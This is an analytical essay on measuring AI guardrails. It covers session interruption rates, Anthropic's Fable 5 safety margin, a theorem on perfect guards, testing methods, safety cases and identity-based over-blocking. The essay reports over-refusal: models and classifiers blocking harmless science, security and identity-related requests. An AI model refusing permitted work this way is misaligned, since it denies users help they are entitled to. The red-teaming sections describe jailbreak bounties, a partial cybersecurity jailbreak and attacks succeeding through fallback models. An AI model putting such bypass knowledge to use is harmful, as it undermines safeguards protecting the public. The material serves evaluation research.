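1 − (1 − f)^n

With a flag rate of 0.1%, about 4.9% of 50-request sessions would have at least one interruption. An AI agent that makes 500 requests on a long programming task would have a 39% chance of at least one interruption. To keep interruptions below 1% of 50-request sessions, the developer would need a flag rate of about 0.02% per request.

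Real requests are not flagged independently. Anthropic warns that a flagged request that stays in a Fable conversation can trigger another fallback, and flags also cluster in certain kinds of work. If 1,000 sessions of 50 requests each produce 50 flags in total, flags that fall at random affect about 49 sessions. If the flags come five per session, they affect only 10 sessions, but the users in those sessions may find the product unusable.

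Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 fell back to another model in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this figure includes correct blocks, so it gives an upper bound on total disruption but doesn't measure the false positive rate. It is also hard to compare with a rate per request, because the conversion depends on session length. If each session had 50 independent requests, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.1% of requests. With ten requests per session, it would mean about 0.5%.

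The average also hides large differences between subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes tests of Fable 5 in which Vals AI used Opus 4.8 to answer the questions Fable 5 refused. Counting those refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The safeguards must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions, even though these were test questions and not attempts to build a weapon.

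A developer can reduce interventions per session by allowing more activity, without making the detector more accurate. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. It also described the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the reduction came from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws.

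### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic chose to accept many of these interruptions by setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this blocked area a safety margin, and a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic says it can adjust the margin, which it made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

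In terms of the cost rule, the company lowered the threshold because it judged a miss to be very harmful. Many of the resulting false positives come from the low threshold rather than from mistakes by the classifier. For example, if the threshold were 1%, the guardrail would block a request that a perfectly calibrated classifier gave a 2% chance of being harmful.

One argument for the margin is that a more capable model makes each miss more dangerous. Anthropic again chose a wider margin for this reason with Fable 5.1, which was better at hacking. Without safeguards, the underlying model produced working Firefox exploits in 98% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for its predecessor. Anthropic still expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, though more than on Opus 5. This is possible because a better detector or a narrower rule can remove more mistaken blocks than a lower threshold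 adds.

The margin also protects against some jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour. If the classifier begins blocking well before requests become dangerous, someone who gets slightly past it may reach only content that was probably harmless. The company puts the Amazon researchers' findings in this category. The margin therefore gives more protection than a threshold set exactly where requests become dangerous, but it does little against a universal jailbreak.

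Anthropic also argued that waiting for a narrower rule would have delayed the launch. This is persuasive for most users, because a fallback in one session out of 20 is a minor inconvenience compared with having no access to the model. But a biologist whose work falls entirely inside the margin gained very little from the launch.

The French article *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* reports that security researchers were frustrated when simple tasks such as code analysis triggered the safeguards. Anthropic had expected users to be frustrated, so the dispute is about whether catching more harmful requests justified the needless blocks. Anthropic's explanations show the margin as a diagram but give no figure for how many additional harmful requests it catches. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can calculate the number of needless blocks per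 extra catch, as in the example with 60.

The complaint about false alarms is strongest in cybersecurity, where they can reduce safety by stopping a defender from finding a flaw, which then stays open. The case for a wide safety margin is stronger in biology, because one successful attack could do irreversible damage, but a false alarm may still block a researcher who is working on a treatment.

### The limits of a perfect guardrail

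A guardrail that made no mistakes would remove some of these trade-offs, but Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that for some policies no such guardrail can exist.

The proof treats a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always ends by either blocking or passing the output. It is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The proof also assumes that the language model could produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices. Under these conditions, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text is forbidden.

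If an algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden, the developer can use it as the guard. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can use it to decide whether a particular text is forbidden. They run the language model on every combination of prompt and random choices, one after another, until it produces that text. The search must end because the model can produce any text. They then give the guard the prompt and the text, and its verdict is the answer. An exact guard therefore cannot exist for a policy that has no such algorithm.

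If a policy is undecidable, no algorithm can classify every text correctly, and every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect. A guard that never makes one kind of mistake, either passing forbidden texts or blocking permitted ones, must therefore make infinitely many of the other kind.

A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because a program can search for them, but a ban on every program that would ever delete a user's files is undecidable. Given any program, one can write a second that runs the first silently, then deletes the files if the first finishes. Deciding whether the second program is harmful therefore requires deciding whether the first ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Amer and colleagues prove similar results for a policy against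 false statements of arithmetic and for one against messages that would lead an idealised reader to do harm. The latter result does not apply to persuading real people, because the idealised reader follows every instruction exactly and has unlimited time and memory.

The theorem sets no minimum on the error rate in everyday use, because even infinitely many mistakes can all fall on texts that a model almost never writes. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. This guard passes a finite list of common permitted texts and blocks everything else. For an undecidable policy, however, no general procedure can produce such a list.

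The theorem does not apply to a model with a maximum answer length. Such a model has a finite number of possible outputs, so a complete table of correct verdicts exists in principle. With 100,000 possible tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens, the table would need 10^5,000 entries, far too many for a developer to use. Amer and colleagues say only that the theorem doesn't rule out a practical exact guard for a particular system with such a limit.

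Most of the errors described so far have more ordinary causes than undecidability, such as inconsistent labels, so a developer can't justify a 5% false positive rate by citing the theorem.

A low average error rate doesn't guarantee safety either, because attackers choose their own inputs. If a share α of uses are attacks, a share σ of those attacks succeed, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. For example, one use in a million might be an attack, with a tenth of attacks succeeding and each success as bad as 10 million false alarms. Only one use in 10 million would then be a successful attack, but the expected loss would equal that of a false alarm on every use.

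Amer and colleagues recommend replacing a rule that a system must never produce some kind of content with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and kind of attacker. Some other rules can be enforced exactly. For example, a monitor that checks each of a program's actions before it runs, and can stop it, can block every attempt to delete a file without predicting what the program will do. This works only if the developer can list the harmful actions in advance, and some harmful programs use only ordinary actions, such as writing a file.

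They also argue that developers shouldn't assume that extra blocking is safe, since it might withhold a warning or remedy that somebody needs. The theorem doesn't show that any blocked text was valuable, but the cost rule can account for that possibility. Suppose again that a miss is 99 times as bad as an ordinary false alarm. If one false alarm in 100 also left open a flaw as damaging as a miss, the average false alarm would be almost twice as bad, and the threshold would rise from 1% to about 2%.

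## Testing the guardrail before release

A developer can get the recall and false positive rate for the cost rule only by testing the guardrail. Figures from a single test rarely hold in live use, so it makes sense to run several tests, starting with the cheapest.

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy examples held out of training | Whether the detector learned the written rule | Kinds of text nobody thought to include |
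| Harmless look-alikes | Whether it reacts to alarming words rather than meaning | How often such text turns up in live use |
| Public benchmarks | How it compares with other detectors | The developer's own policy and base rate |
| Red-teaming | How much effort it takes to get past the guardrail | Attacks the testers did not think of |
| Shadow deployment | How many real messages it would flag | Most of its misses, and how people react to a block |
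| Test of the whole product | What users actually receive | Failures too rare to appear in a test |

### A self-harm detector that passed its first test

Testing on held-out examples can be misleading if they come from the same source as the training data. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes an IBM detector that did very well on held-out examples but badly on the text it was meant to screen.

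The researchers trained the detector on Reddit posts, labelling those from a forum about suicide as self-harm and those from a forum for teenagers as harmless. They then tested the detector on 20,000 prompts and answers from IBM's internal logs of language model use, and later retrained it.

| | Held-out Reddit posts | Logs, original detector | Logs, retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.1% | 30.2% | 82.2% |
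| Recall | 96.0% | 36.0% | 93.3% |
| False positive rate | 1.77% | 0.37% | 0.09% |

These rates imply that 89 of the logged texts were harmful. The original detector found 32 of them and wrongly flagged 74 harmless texts.

Precision fell because only 0.4% of the logs were harmful, compared with about half of the Reddit test posts. Zhang and Ren blame the drop on machine-written text and a wider range of topics, and warn that false refusals make such guardrails almost unusable. But the false positive rate was lower on the logs than on Reddit. If the detector had kept its Reddit error rates, its precision on the logs would have been about 20%, below the 30% it achieved. The new kind of text reduced recall instead. The detector missed 57 harmful texts, and users rarely complain about misses like these.

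In another experiment, a language model paraphrased the Reddit test posts, and a similarity measure suggested that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Precision barely changed, but recall fell from 96% to 70%. Zhang and Ren take this as proof that machine-written text is harder for the detector. However, one of the paraphrases they print omits the lines in which the writer describes feeling alone, so missing content may explain some of the fall.

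To fix the detector, the researchers ran it on the logs and had people check what it flagged. They put some of the false alarms into a third training category, "neutral", and trained a new version on all three categories. It found 83 of the 89 harmful texts, with 18 false alarms. A simpler version, which used the false alarms as its only harmless examples, found 85, with 28 false alarms.

The improvement may be smaller in practice. Zhang and Ren do not say whether they kept the logs used for retraining separate from those used for testing. They also kept only texts on which all five human labellers agreed, which removed the ambiguous cases that cause many of a guardrail's mistakes. Still, a developer can copy the basic method of collecting false alarms from the product's own traffic and holding some back for the next test.

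### Harmless look-alikes

Developers can't collect false alarms from live use before a first release, so they also write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, a hand-written set from 2023, has 250 safe prompts containing words that often appear in unsafe requests, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 prompts that language models produced by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones.

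The lower the acceptable error rate, the larger the test set has to be. If a guardrail blocks none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, its actual false positive rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. XSTest's unsafe prompts are also needed, because a guardrail that blocks nothing would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

Recent models do very well on tests like these. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 on sensitive but acceptable requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model refused 0.01% of them without a system prompt and 0.49% with the one used in Claude's app. The app's prompt also raised the share of harmless responses to harmful requests from 96.9% to 98.5%, so the extra refusals brought some benefit. These figures are averages across the seven languages, so the results in one language could still be poor.

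These low rates seem to contradict outside test results. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The two tests cover different subjects, since Anthropic built its set around its usage policy rather than ordinary scientific work. Anthropic also reports Fable's results with model switching on, so a harmless question that Opus answered presumably did not count as a refusal. A developer who relied on the 0.01% figure would not have expected the complaints from biologists.

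### What an average F1 score leaves out

Public benchmarks let a developer compare guard models before choosing one. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guard models by their average F1 on three public datasets. NVIDIA partnered with Artificial Analysis on the project, and at least four of the ranked models are NVIDIA's. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently, and it publishes the prompts it used. WildGuard, another ranked model, may have an advantage because it comes from the same institute as WildGuardTest, one of the three datasets.

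Each of the three datasets counts for a third of the final score, although they differ greatly in size. WildGuardTest contributed 1,699 prompts, some written by people and some by models. ToxicChat contributed 5,083 real prompts from a public chatbot demonstration, about 7% of them toxic. XSTest contributed 450 prompts, 44% of them unsafe. One XSTest prompt therefore has roughly 11 times the weight of one ToxicChat prompt.

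A guard's F1 score changes with the share of prompts that are harmful, even if its error rates stay the same. The table shows two invented guards. Guard A catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Guard B catches 80% and wrongly flags 1%.

| Share of prompts that are harmful | F1 of guard A | F1 of guard B |
|---|---|---|
| 44%, as in XSTest | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 7%, as in ToxicChat | 0.58 | 0.83 |
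| 0.05%, as in the earlier example of live traffic | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Guard A scores higher on the first dataset and lower on the second, so the average depends on which datasets the tester includes. Neither score predicts the F1 on live traffic. The live-traffic F1 in the last row doesn't settle the choice either, because guard A would still be better for a developer who considers missing harmful content much worse than blocking safe content. Artificial Analysis recognises the problem and also reports recall and the share of safe content allowed, which developers can combine with their own base rate and how serious they consider each type of error.

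Error rates can also change when a guard is used on new text, as happened with IBM's detector. Artificial Analysis tested only users' prompts, so its results don't measure how well the guards judge a model's answers. It also wrote one broad policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and used it on all three datasets. That is a fair way to compare models, but a developer who wants to use gpt-oss-safeguard to enforce a different policy would have to test it again.

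### Red-teaming Claude Fable 5

Red-teaming gives better evidence than benchmarks of how well a guardrail resists determined attackers, because red-teamers adapt their prompts to the guardrail and most benchmark prompts are not adapted to it. At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic announced that an outside bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. It also said that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one, and that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was "likely impossible".

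The figure of 1,000 hours is an estimate based on about 100,000 attempts, according to Anthropic's system card. That is 36 seconds per attempt, so many were probably quick variations on earlier ones. The participants attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's, so most of the effort went into a system that differed from the released one, as with the prototype of Constitutional Classifiers. They got past the safeguards on two individual tasks, both among the simpler ones. A private competition on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Neither group had direct programming access to the model, which real attackers can buy.

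The AI Security Institute tested the final version of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours, its experts found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably complete a long one. The institute warned that these results were interim and that the time taken did not measure how robust the safeguards were.

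Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of the harmful requests. The two results are compatible because a test of known techniques measures only whether those techniques still work. An hour of testing also isn't equivalent across groups. A few specialists got further in days than a crowd did in an estimated 1,000 hours, although the two groups worked under different conditions.

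Anthropic chose test tasks that its older models could usually complete, so a failure would point to the safeguards rather than to a lack of ability. An automated attacker completed 73% of a set of short tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Other developers could choose tasks the same way to avoid crediting a guardrail for stopping an attack that the model could not have carried out anyway.

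These tests did not find the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported within days of the launch. At the time there was no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score four things:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
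- how many kinds of task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets a 0, whatever its other scores. The Amazon finding would probably score at or near 0, because weaker models could do the same things. Such a scale helps testers report more than a count of successes, but a developer grading its own product has a reason to be lenient. The draft partly guards against this by letting reviewers raise the calculated level but not lower it.

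### Shadow deployment

Red-teaming shows little about ordinary users, but shadow deployment lets reviewers check what the guardrail would have flagged in live traffic. A new product has no traffic of its own, so the developer has to use traffic from an earlier model or a limited trial, whose users may ask for different things.

This works much better for false alarms than for misses. In the earlier example of a million messages, the detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% flags about 550, which a small team could read. The 50 harmful messages it misses are scattered among more than 999,000 others. A reviewer who read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged messages would have about a 61% chance of finding none of the 50.

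A developer can look for misses more efficiently by comparing the guardrail with a slower, more accurate detector. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison from Anthropic. After each answer, the system prompts Claude for a short assessment of whether the conversation is harmful. The assessment comes too late to block that answer, but it takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

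The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so harmful conversations that both classifiers missed do not lower it. Zhang and colleagues also say that since June the method has found large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is a good reason to compare different detectors instead of assuming the strongest one is right.

A shadow deployment also can't show how people respond to being blocked, because it doesn't block anyone. Some people with harmless questions would rephrase them and others would give up, while attackers would change their approach.

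### Testing the whole product

To find out what users experience, a developer has to enforce the guardrail and test it together with the model, the system prompt and any fallback. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 scored 93% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond with fallback to Opus 4.8, but 56% when refusals were counted as wrong answers. The same underlying model scored 94% without safeguards in Anthropic's own test.

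Each score applies to a different product. Someone using Claude's app, where fallback is automatic, would have lost almost nothing on these questions. A business that had not turned on fallback would have received no answer to more than a third of them, which lowers the score but does not mean that Fable knew less science. Both scores describe the launch settings. Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

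Fallback helps less when the weaker model struggles with the task. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback mattered most on SRE Bench, where a fallback model took part in 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.9%, or 10.7% if those 195 tasks all counted as failures. This implies that Fable 5.1 succeeded on 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), compared with 32 successes on the 195 tasks that involved fallback (16%). The safeguards may have intervened on harder tasks, so this gap doesn't show how much they lowered the success rate.

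A fairer comparison runs the same model on the same tasks with and without safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, points to one such comparison in Anthropic's launch material for Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs, the model scored 60.9% with fewer safeguards and 55.8% as Fable. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks where its cybersecurity safeguards intervened, though the benchmark is not about cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true gap could be noticeably larger or smaller than five points.

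The same post describes a danger that testing the classifier alone would not reveal. In one of Anthropic's tests of attacks on AI agents, the safeguards passed 64% of requests to a fallback model. Every successful attack came through a fallback, and none succeeded in the 2,826 cases where Fable 5.1 answered directly. The fallback models probably received the more suspicious requests, so this does not prove that they would do worse than Fable 5.1 on the same requests. But users get the combined system, and its resistance to attack depends partly on the fallback model.

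The timing of a block matters too. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that on several of its benchmarks most refusals came after Fable 5.1 had begun an analysis. By then it had typically written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. A benchmark of single questions would not show this lost work.

The system prompt can matter even more than the classifier. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time without a system prompt and 96% of the time with the Claude app's prompt. The test was small, with margins of error of 14 and 6 points respectively, but the 38-point gap is much larger than either. Businesses that build their own products on Fable 5 don't automatically get the app's prompt, so they can't assume their products will respond appropriately as often.

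Testers also need to know which model wrote each answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Claude Code recorded model switches in a separate log rather than in the answer. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, now records which model wrote each response. Some safeguards also make outside testing harder. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required prompts to be kept for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

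### From test results to a safety case

The developer must use all these results to decide whether to release the product. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets one out for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses that estimate to model how many people would still succeed in causing harm. It keeps updating the result after release.

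Anthropic's published argument about Fable 5 and cybersecurity can be organized similarly, although the company does not present it as a safety case.

1. When nobody tries to evade the safeguards, they detect dangerous work. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, after an average of 27 turns.
2. A flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, so the user gets no more help than an existing model already offers.
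3. Evading the safeguards is slow and costly enough for Anthropic to notice and respond before anyone can do so on a large scale.

The evidence is fairly direct for the first two steps but weaker for the third. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The AI Security Institute's experts partly succeeded in about two days. They could not reliably complete a long attack, so their result does not refute Anthropic's expectation, but it suggests the margin is small. The third step also depends on how quickly Anthropic can detect and fix a bypass, which red-teaming before release does not measure.

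An example with invented numbers shows why that speed matters. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a serious attack, and a tenth of them would succeed without safeguards. If only 2% have the skill and patience to get past the safeguards, successful attacks fall from 100 a year to 2. Now suppose someone publishes a working bypass, and the developer takes a month to fix it. About 83 people would make their attempt during that month without the safeguards stopping them, and about 8 would succeed, four times as many as in the rest of the year. If the developer fixed the bypass in three days, less than one successful attack would be expected in that time. In this example, the developer would prevent more attacks by responding faster than by making the safeguards twice as hard to bypass.

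The result depends heavily on guesses such as the 1,000 attackers and the 2%, so a developer should show how the conclusion changes when those guesses change. It should also say in advance which findings would overturn the case, such as a universal jailbreak that works for longer than the planned response time. Otherwise, as the launch date approaches, the developer will be strongly tempted to explain away a bad result.

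A safety case of this kind covers only the harm that gets past the guardrail. A guardrail that blocked every request would satisfy it, so the developer also needs a limit on how often the finished product fails harmless users.

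## Measuring who is wrongly blocked

A product can stay within its limit on wrongful blocks while one group of users gets far more of them than everyone else. Suppose 2% of harmless messages mention being gay. If a guardrail blocks 1% of those and 0.08% of the rest, its overall false positive rate is about 0.1%, but a harmless message that mentions being gay is about 12 times as likely to be blocked as one that doesn't. Developers have to measure errors separately for each group to find gaps like this.

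### How one threshold produces unequal errors

Using the same threshold for everyone doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the scores can be skewed. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with more than five million queries. They found that in one public dataset, 85% of sentences containing neutral words for minority groups were labeled as hate speech. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat those words as evidence of hate.

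On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences scored 0.24 higher on average when they contained the word "gay" instead of a term for the majority group. An increase of that size would raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.3 to 0.54, above a threshold of 0.5.

By contrast, words for Latino and Asian people raised the scores very little, and sometimes lowered them. The researchers suspect that the services' training data contained too few attacks on these groups, so the classifiers score real attacks too low. The same threshold then protects these groups less.

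### Three people a guardrail can wrong

A wrongful block most obviously harms the speaker. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives the example of a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. Meta's Llama 3 8B refused to respond, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

A guardrail can also harm the people being discussed. Blocking a neutral explanation of transgender healthcare makes accurate information about transgender people harder to find, even if the user who asked is not transgender. A third group can be harmed when the guardrail misses abuse directed at them.

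These interests can conflict within one group, or even for one person. A gay man might jokingly use a slur about himself, and a stranger might send him the same word as abuse. A lower threshold protects him from the stranger but blocks his own messages more often. Most public test sets don't identify the author of each text, so researchers can use them to measure how often a guard flags text that mentions a group, but not how often it blocks text written by that group's members.

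### Error rates by group

The basic method is to calculate the false positive and false negative rates for each group, then divide each rate by the reference group's to get a rate ratio. For example, if a guard wrongly flags 6 of 200 harmless messages about one group and 2 of 200 about the reference group, the false positive rates are 3% and 1%, and the ratio is 3.

With so few flags, the difference could easily be chance. If a and b are the numbers of flags, and n and m the numbers of harmless messages, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from the ratio times e^(−1.96s) to the ratio times e^(1.96s), where:

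s = √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

In this example, the interval runs from 0.6 to 14.7 and includes 1, which would mean no difference. With ten times as many messages and the same rates, it would run from 1.8 to 5.0. Developers should report the rates as well as the ratio, because a ratio of 3 could also come from rates of 0.03% and 0.01%.

Groups can also differ in what people write about them. If a test set contains mostly toxic prompts about one group and mostly harmless prompts about another, a model will refuse more prompts about the first even if it treats both groups alike. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by measuring each group's refusal rate separately on harmless and toxic prompts, then averaging the two with the same weights for every group:

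adjusted rate = P(refusal | group, harmless) × P(harmless) + P(refusal | group, toxic) × P(toxic)

On the main dataset, which was about half toxic, the correction changed Llama 3 8B's rates by no more than 1.2 percentage points. It can make a much larger difference on unbalanced data. But it corrects only for toxicity, so other differences, such as how often the texts mention sex, can still distort the comparison.

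### Changing one word at a time

Matched pairs avoid most of this problem by changing only the identity word. Hartmann and colleagues made 34 word pairs, each with one term for a minority and one for a majority. They compared scores on about 26,000 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,000 pairs based on real posts. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the scores in every service they tested. The effect was usually larger in harmless sentences, probably because hateful ones already scored close to the maximum.

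However, swapping the identity in a sentence can change its meaning. A remark about discrimination against Black people may become false, or provocative in a different way, if it refers to white people instead. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) swapped the identities of the person telling a joke and the person hearing it, and found consistent differences in models' refusals and in how the models judged the speaker's intentions. Some of those differences may be reasonable, since a joke that is friendly from one person can be cruel from another.

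Matched tests also need a control, because a verdict may change for reasons unrelated to identity. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested models' decisions about applicants and found no demographic differences large enough for its method to detect. But the verdicts changed with the wording of the question and the position of the information. The paper warns against treating the lack of a demographic gap as "a fairness certificate".

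### An audit of filters and guard models

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audits three guard models and four filters that developers use to clean training data. Each system was tested on English sentences from the web that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. The table shows the share of sentences that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
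|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |
| Filter: list of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Filter: list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Filter: Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Filter: HateBERT hate speech classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

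All three guard models flagged sentences about transgender people roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those about cisgender people. They also flagged sentences about women more often than those about men. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that these systems remove marginalised groups from view twice, once from the training data and again when people use the model.

The rates don't measure wrongful blocks, however, because the sample included only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Suppose the filters flag 1,000 of 10,000 sentences about one group and 200 of 10,000 about another. If a guard then flags 30% of the first set and 60% of the second, its flag rate is twice as high for the second group, even though it flagged 300 of the first group's original 10,000 sentences and only 120 of the second's.

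The sentences about transgender people also contained more sexual vocabulary, which could explain much of the gap. A guard that flagged 90% of the sentences containing a word from the list of sexual terms and none of the others, regardless of the group mentioned, would flag 44% of the cisgender sentences and 69% of the transgender ones. These rates almost exactly match Qwen3Guard's actual rates. For Llama Guard, a similar calculation accounts for about three quarters of the gap.

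This doesn't prove that vocabulary caused the gaps, or that the gaps are fair if it did. Stranisci and colleagues point to earlier research which found that such word lists also catch sex education and neutral words for body parts and identities. A matched test that changed only "transgender" to "cisgender" would help separate the effect of the identity word from that of the surrounding text.

### The 95.9% rate for Central America

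The largest gap in the audit was for Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned the region or its people, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% and MD-Judge 65.9%. The audit does not explain these figures.

Sexual web text is the most likely explanation. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of the same sentences, while the slur list flagged 0.2% and the Dolma classifier 8.1%. Across the ten regions, Qwen3Guard's flag rate also has a correlation of 0.93 with that of the sexual word list. The guard models may therefore have reacted mainly to pornography or escort advertisements that mentioned Central American women, rather than to the region itself.

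A few websites could also have supplied many nearly identical sentences. The audit's confidence intervals for these rates treat each sentence as independent, so such repetition would make them too narrow. Reading a random sample of the flagged sentences would be a quick way to check both explanations.

### What the annotators were asked

The audit also found that human annotators would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guard models flagged. The annotators considered what harm might come from keeping or removing a document, whereas a guard model checks whether a text breaks its policy. The 91.3% is therefore not the share of flags that were mistakes.

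For example, all three guard models flagged an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad. An annotator wanted to keep it because removing it might leave sex workers feeling unrepresented. That is a reason to keep the advertisement in a collection of web text, but it doesn't show that the guard models misapplied their rules on sexual services.

Two linguistics students labelled 500 sentences. Stranisci and colleagues chose the sentences to include more cases where the filters and guard models disagreed, so the 91.3% can't be applied to all flagged content. The students gave the same verdict on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46. The audit counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, so a developer who blocks only content labelled "unsafe" would block less than the audit suggests.

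### Where guard models disagree

The list of harms a guardrail screens for also affects which harmless users it blocks. Stranisci and colleagues ran the guard models on another 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. About a third of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property, and another third privacy. Three quarters of MD-Judge's flags came under "representation and toxicity". Qwen3Guard's largest categories were non-violent illegal acts (24%) and politically sensitive topics (23%).

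Across all the sentences, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard's kappa was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. These differences don't show which model made more mistakes, because each applied its own rules. But a developer who replaces one guard model with another may start blocking a different set of people, even if the models' F1 scores are the same. A political campaigner, for instance, probably has more reason to worry about Qwen3Guard than Llama Guard.

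### Groups that get too much blocking and too little protection

The commercial services in the 2025 audit made both kinds of error. Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's service 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless. It flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. On the full dataset, which covered several groups, Perspective API wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75% of hateful ones. Half of the dataset's statements were harmless, and the hateful half mostly expressed hate indirectly.

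Perspective missed many hateful statements partly because of where its threshold was set. It scored a randomly chosen hateful statement above a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements, but with more false alarms. Most providers let customers choose the threshold, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give them much more guidance on how to do so.

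The services tended to over-block content about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people, and to miss attacks on disabled, Asian and Latino people. They also missed many indirect attacks on LGBTQ people. In the roughly 2,000 mistakes the researchers read, neutral sentences containing an identity word made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives but 6% of Perspective's. The researchers also judged that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives were hateful, so errors in the test labels had inflated its false positive rate.

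Al Hasan and Biswas found similar over-blocking in 2026, when they tested 21 openly available language models without separate guard models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the same dataset. Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones, so a developer can't assume that a model that refuses more often protects people better.

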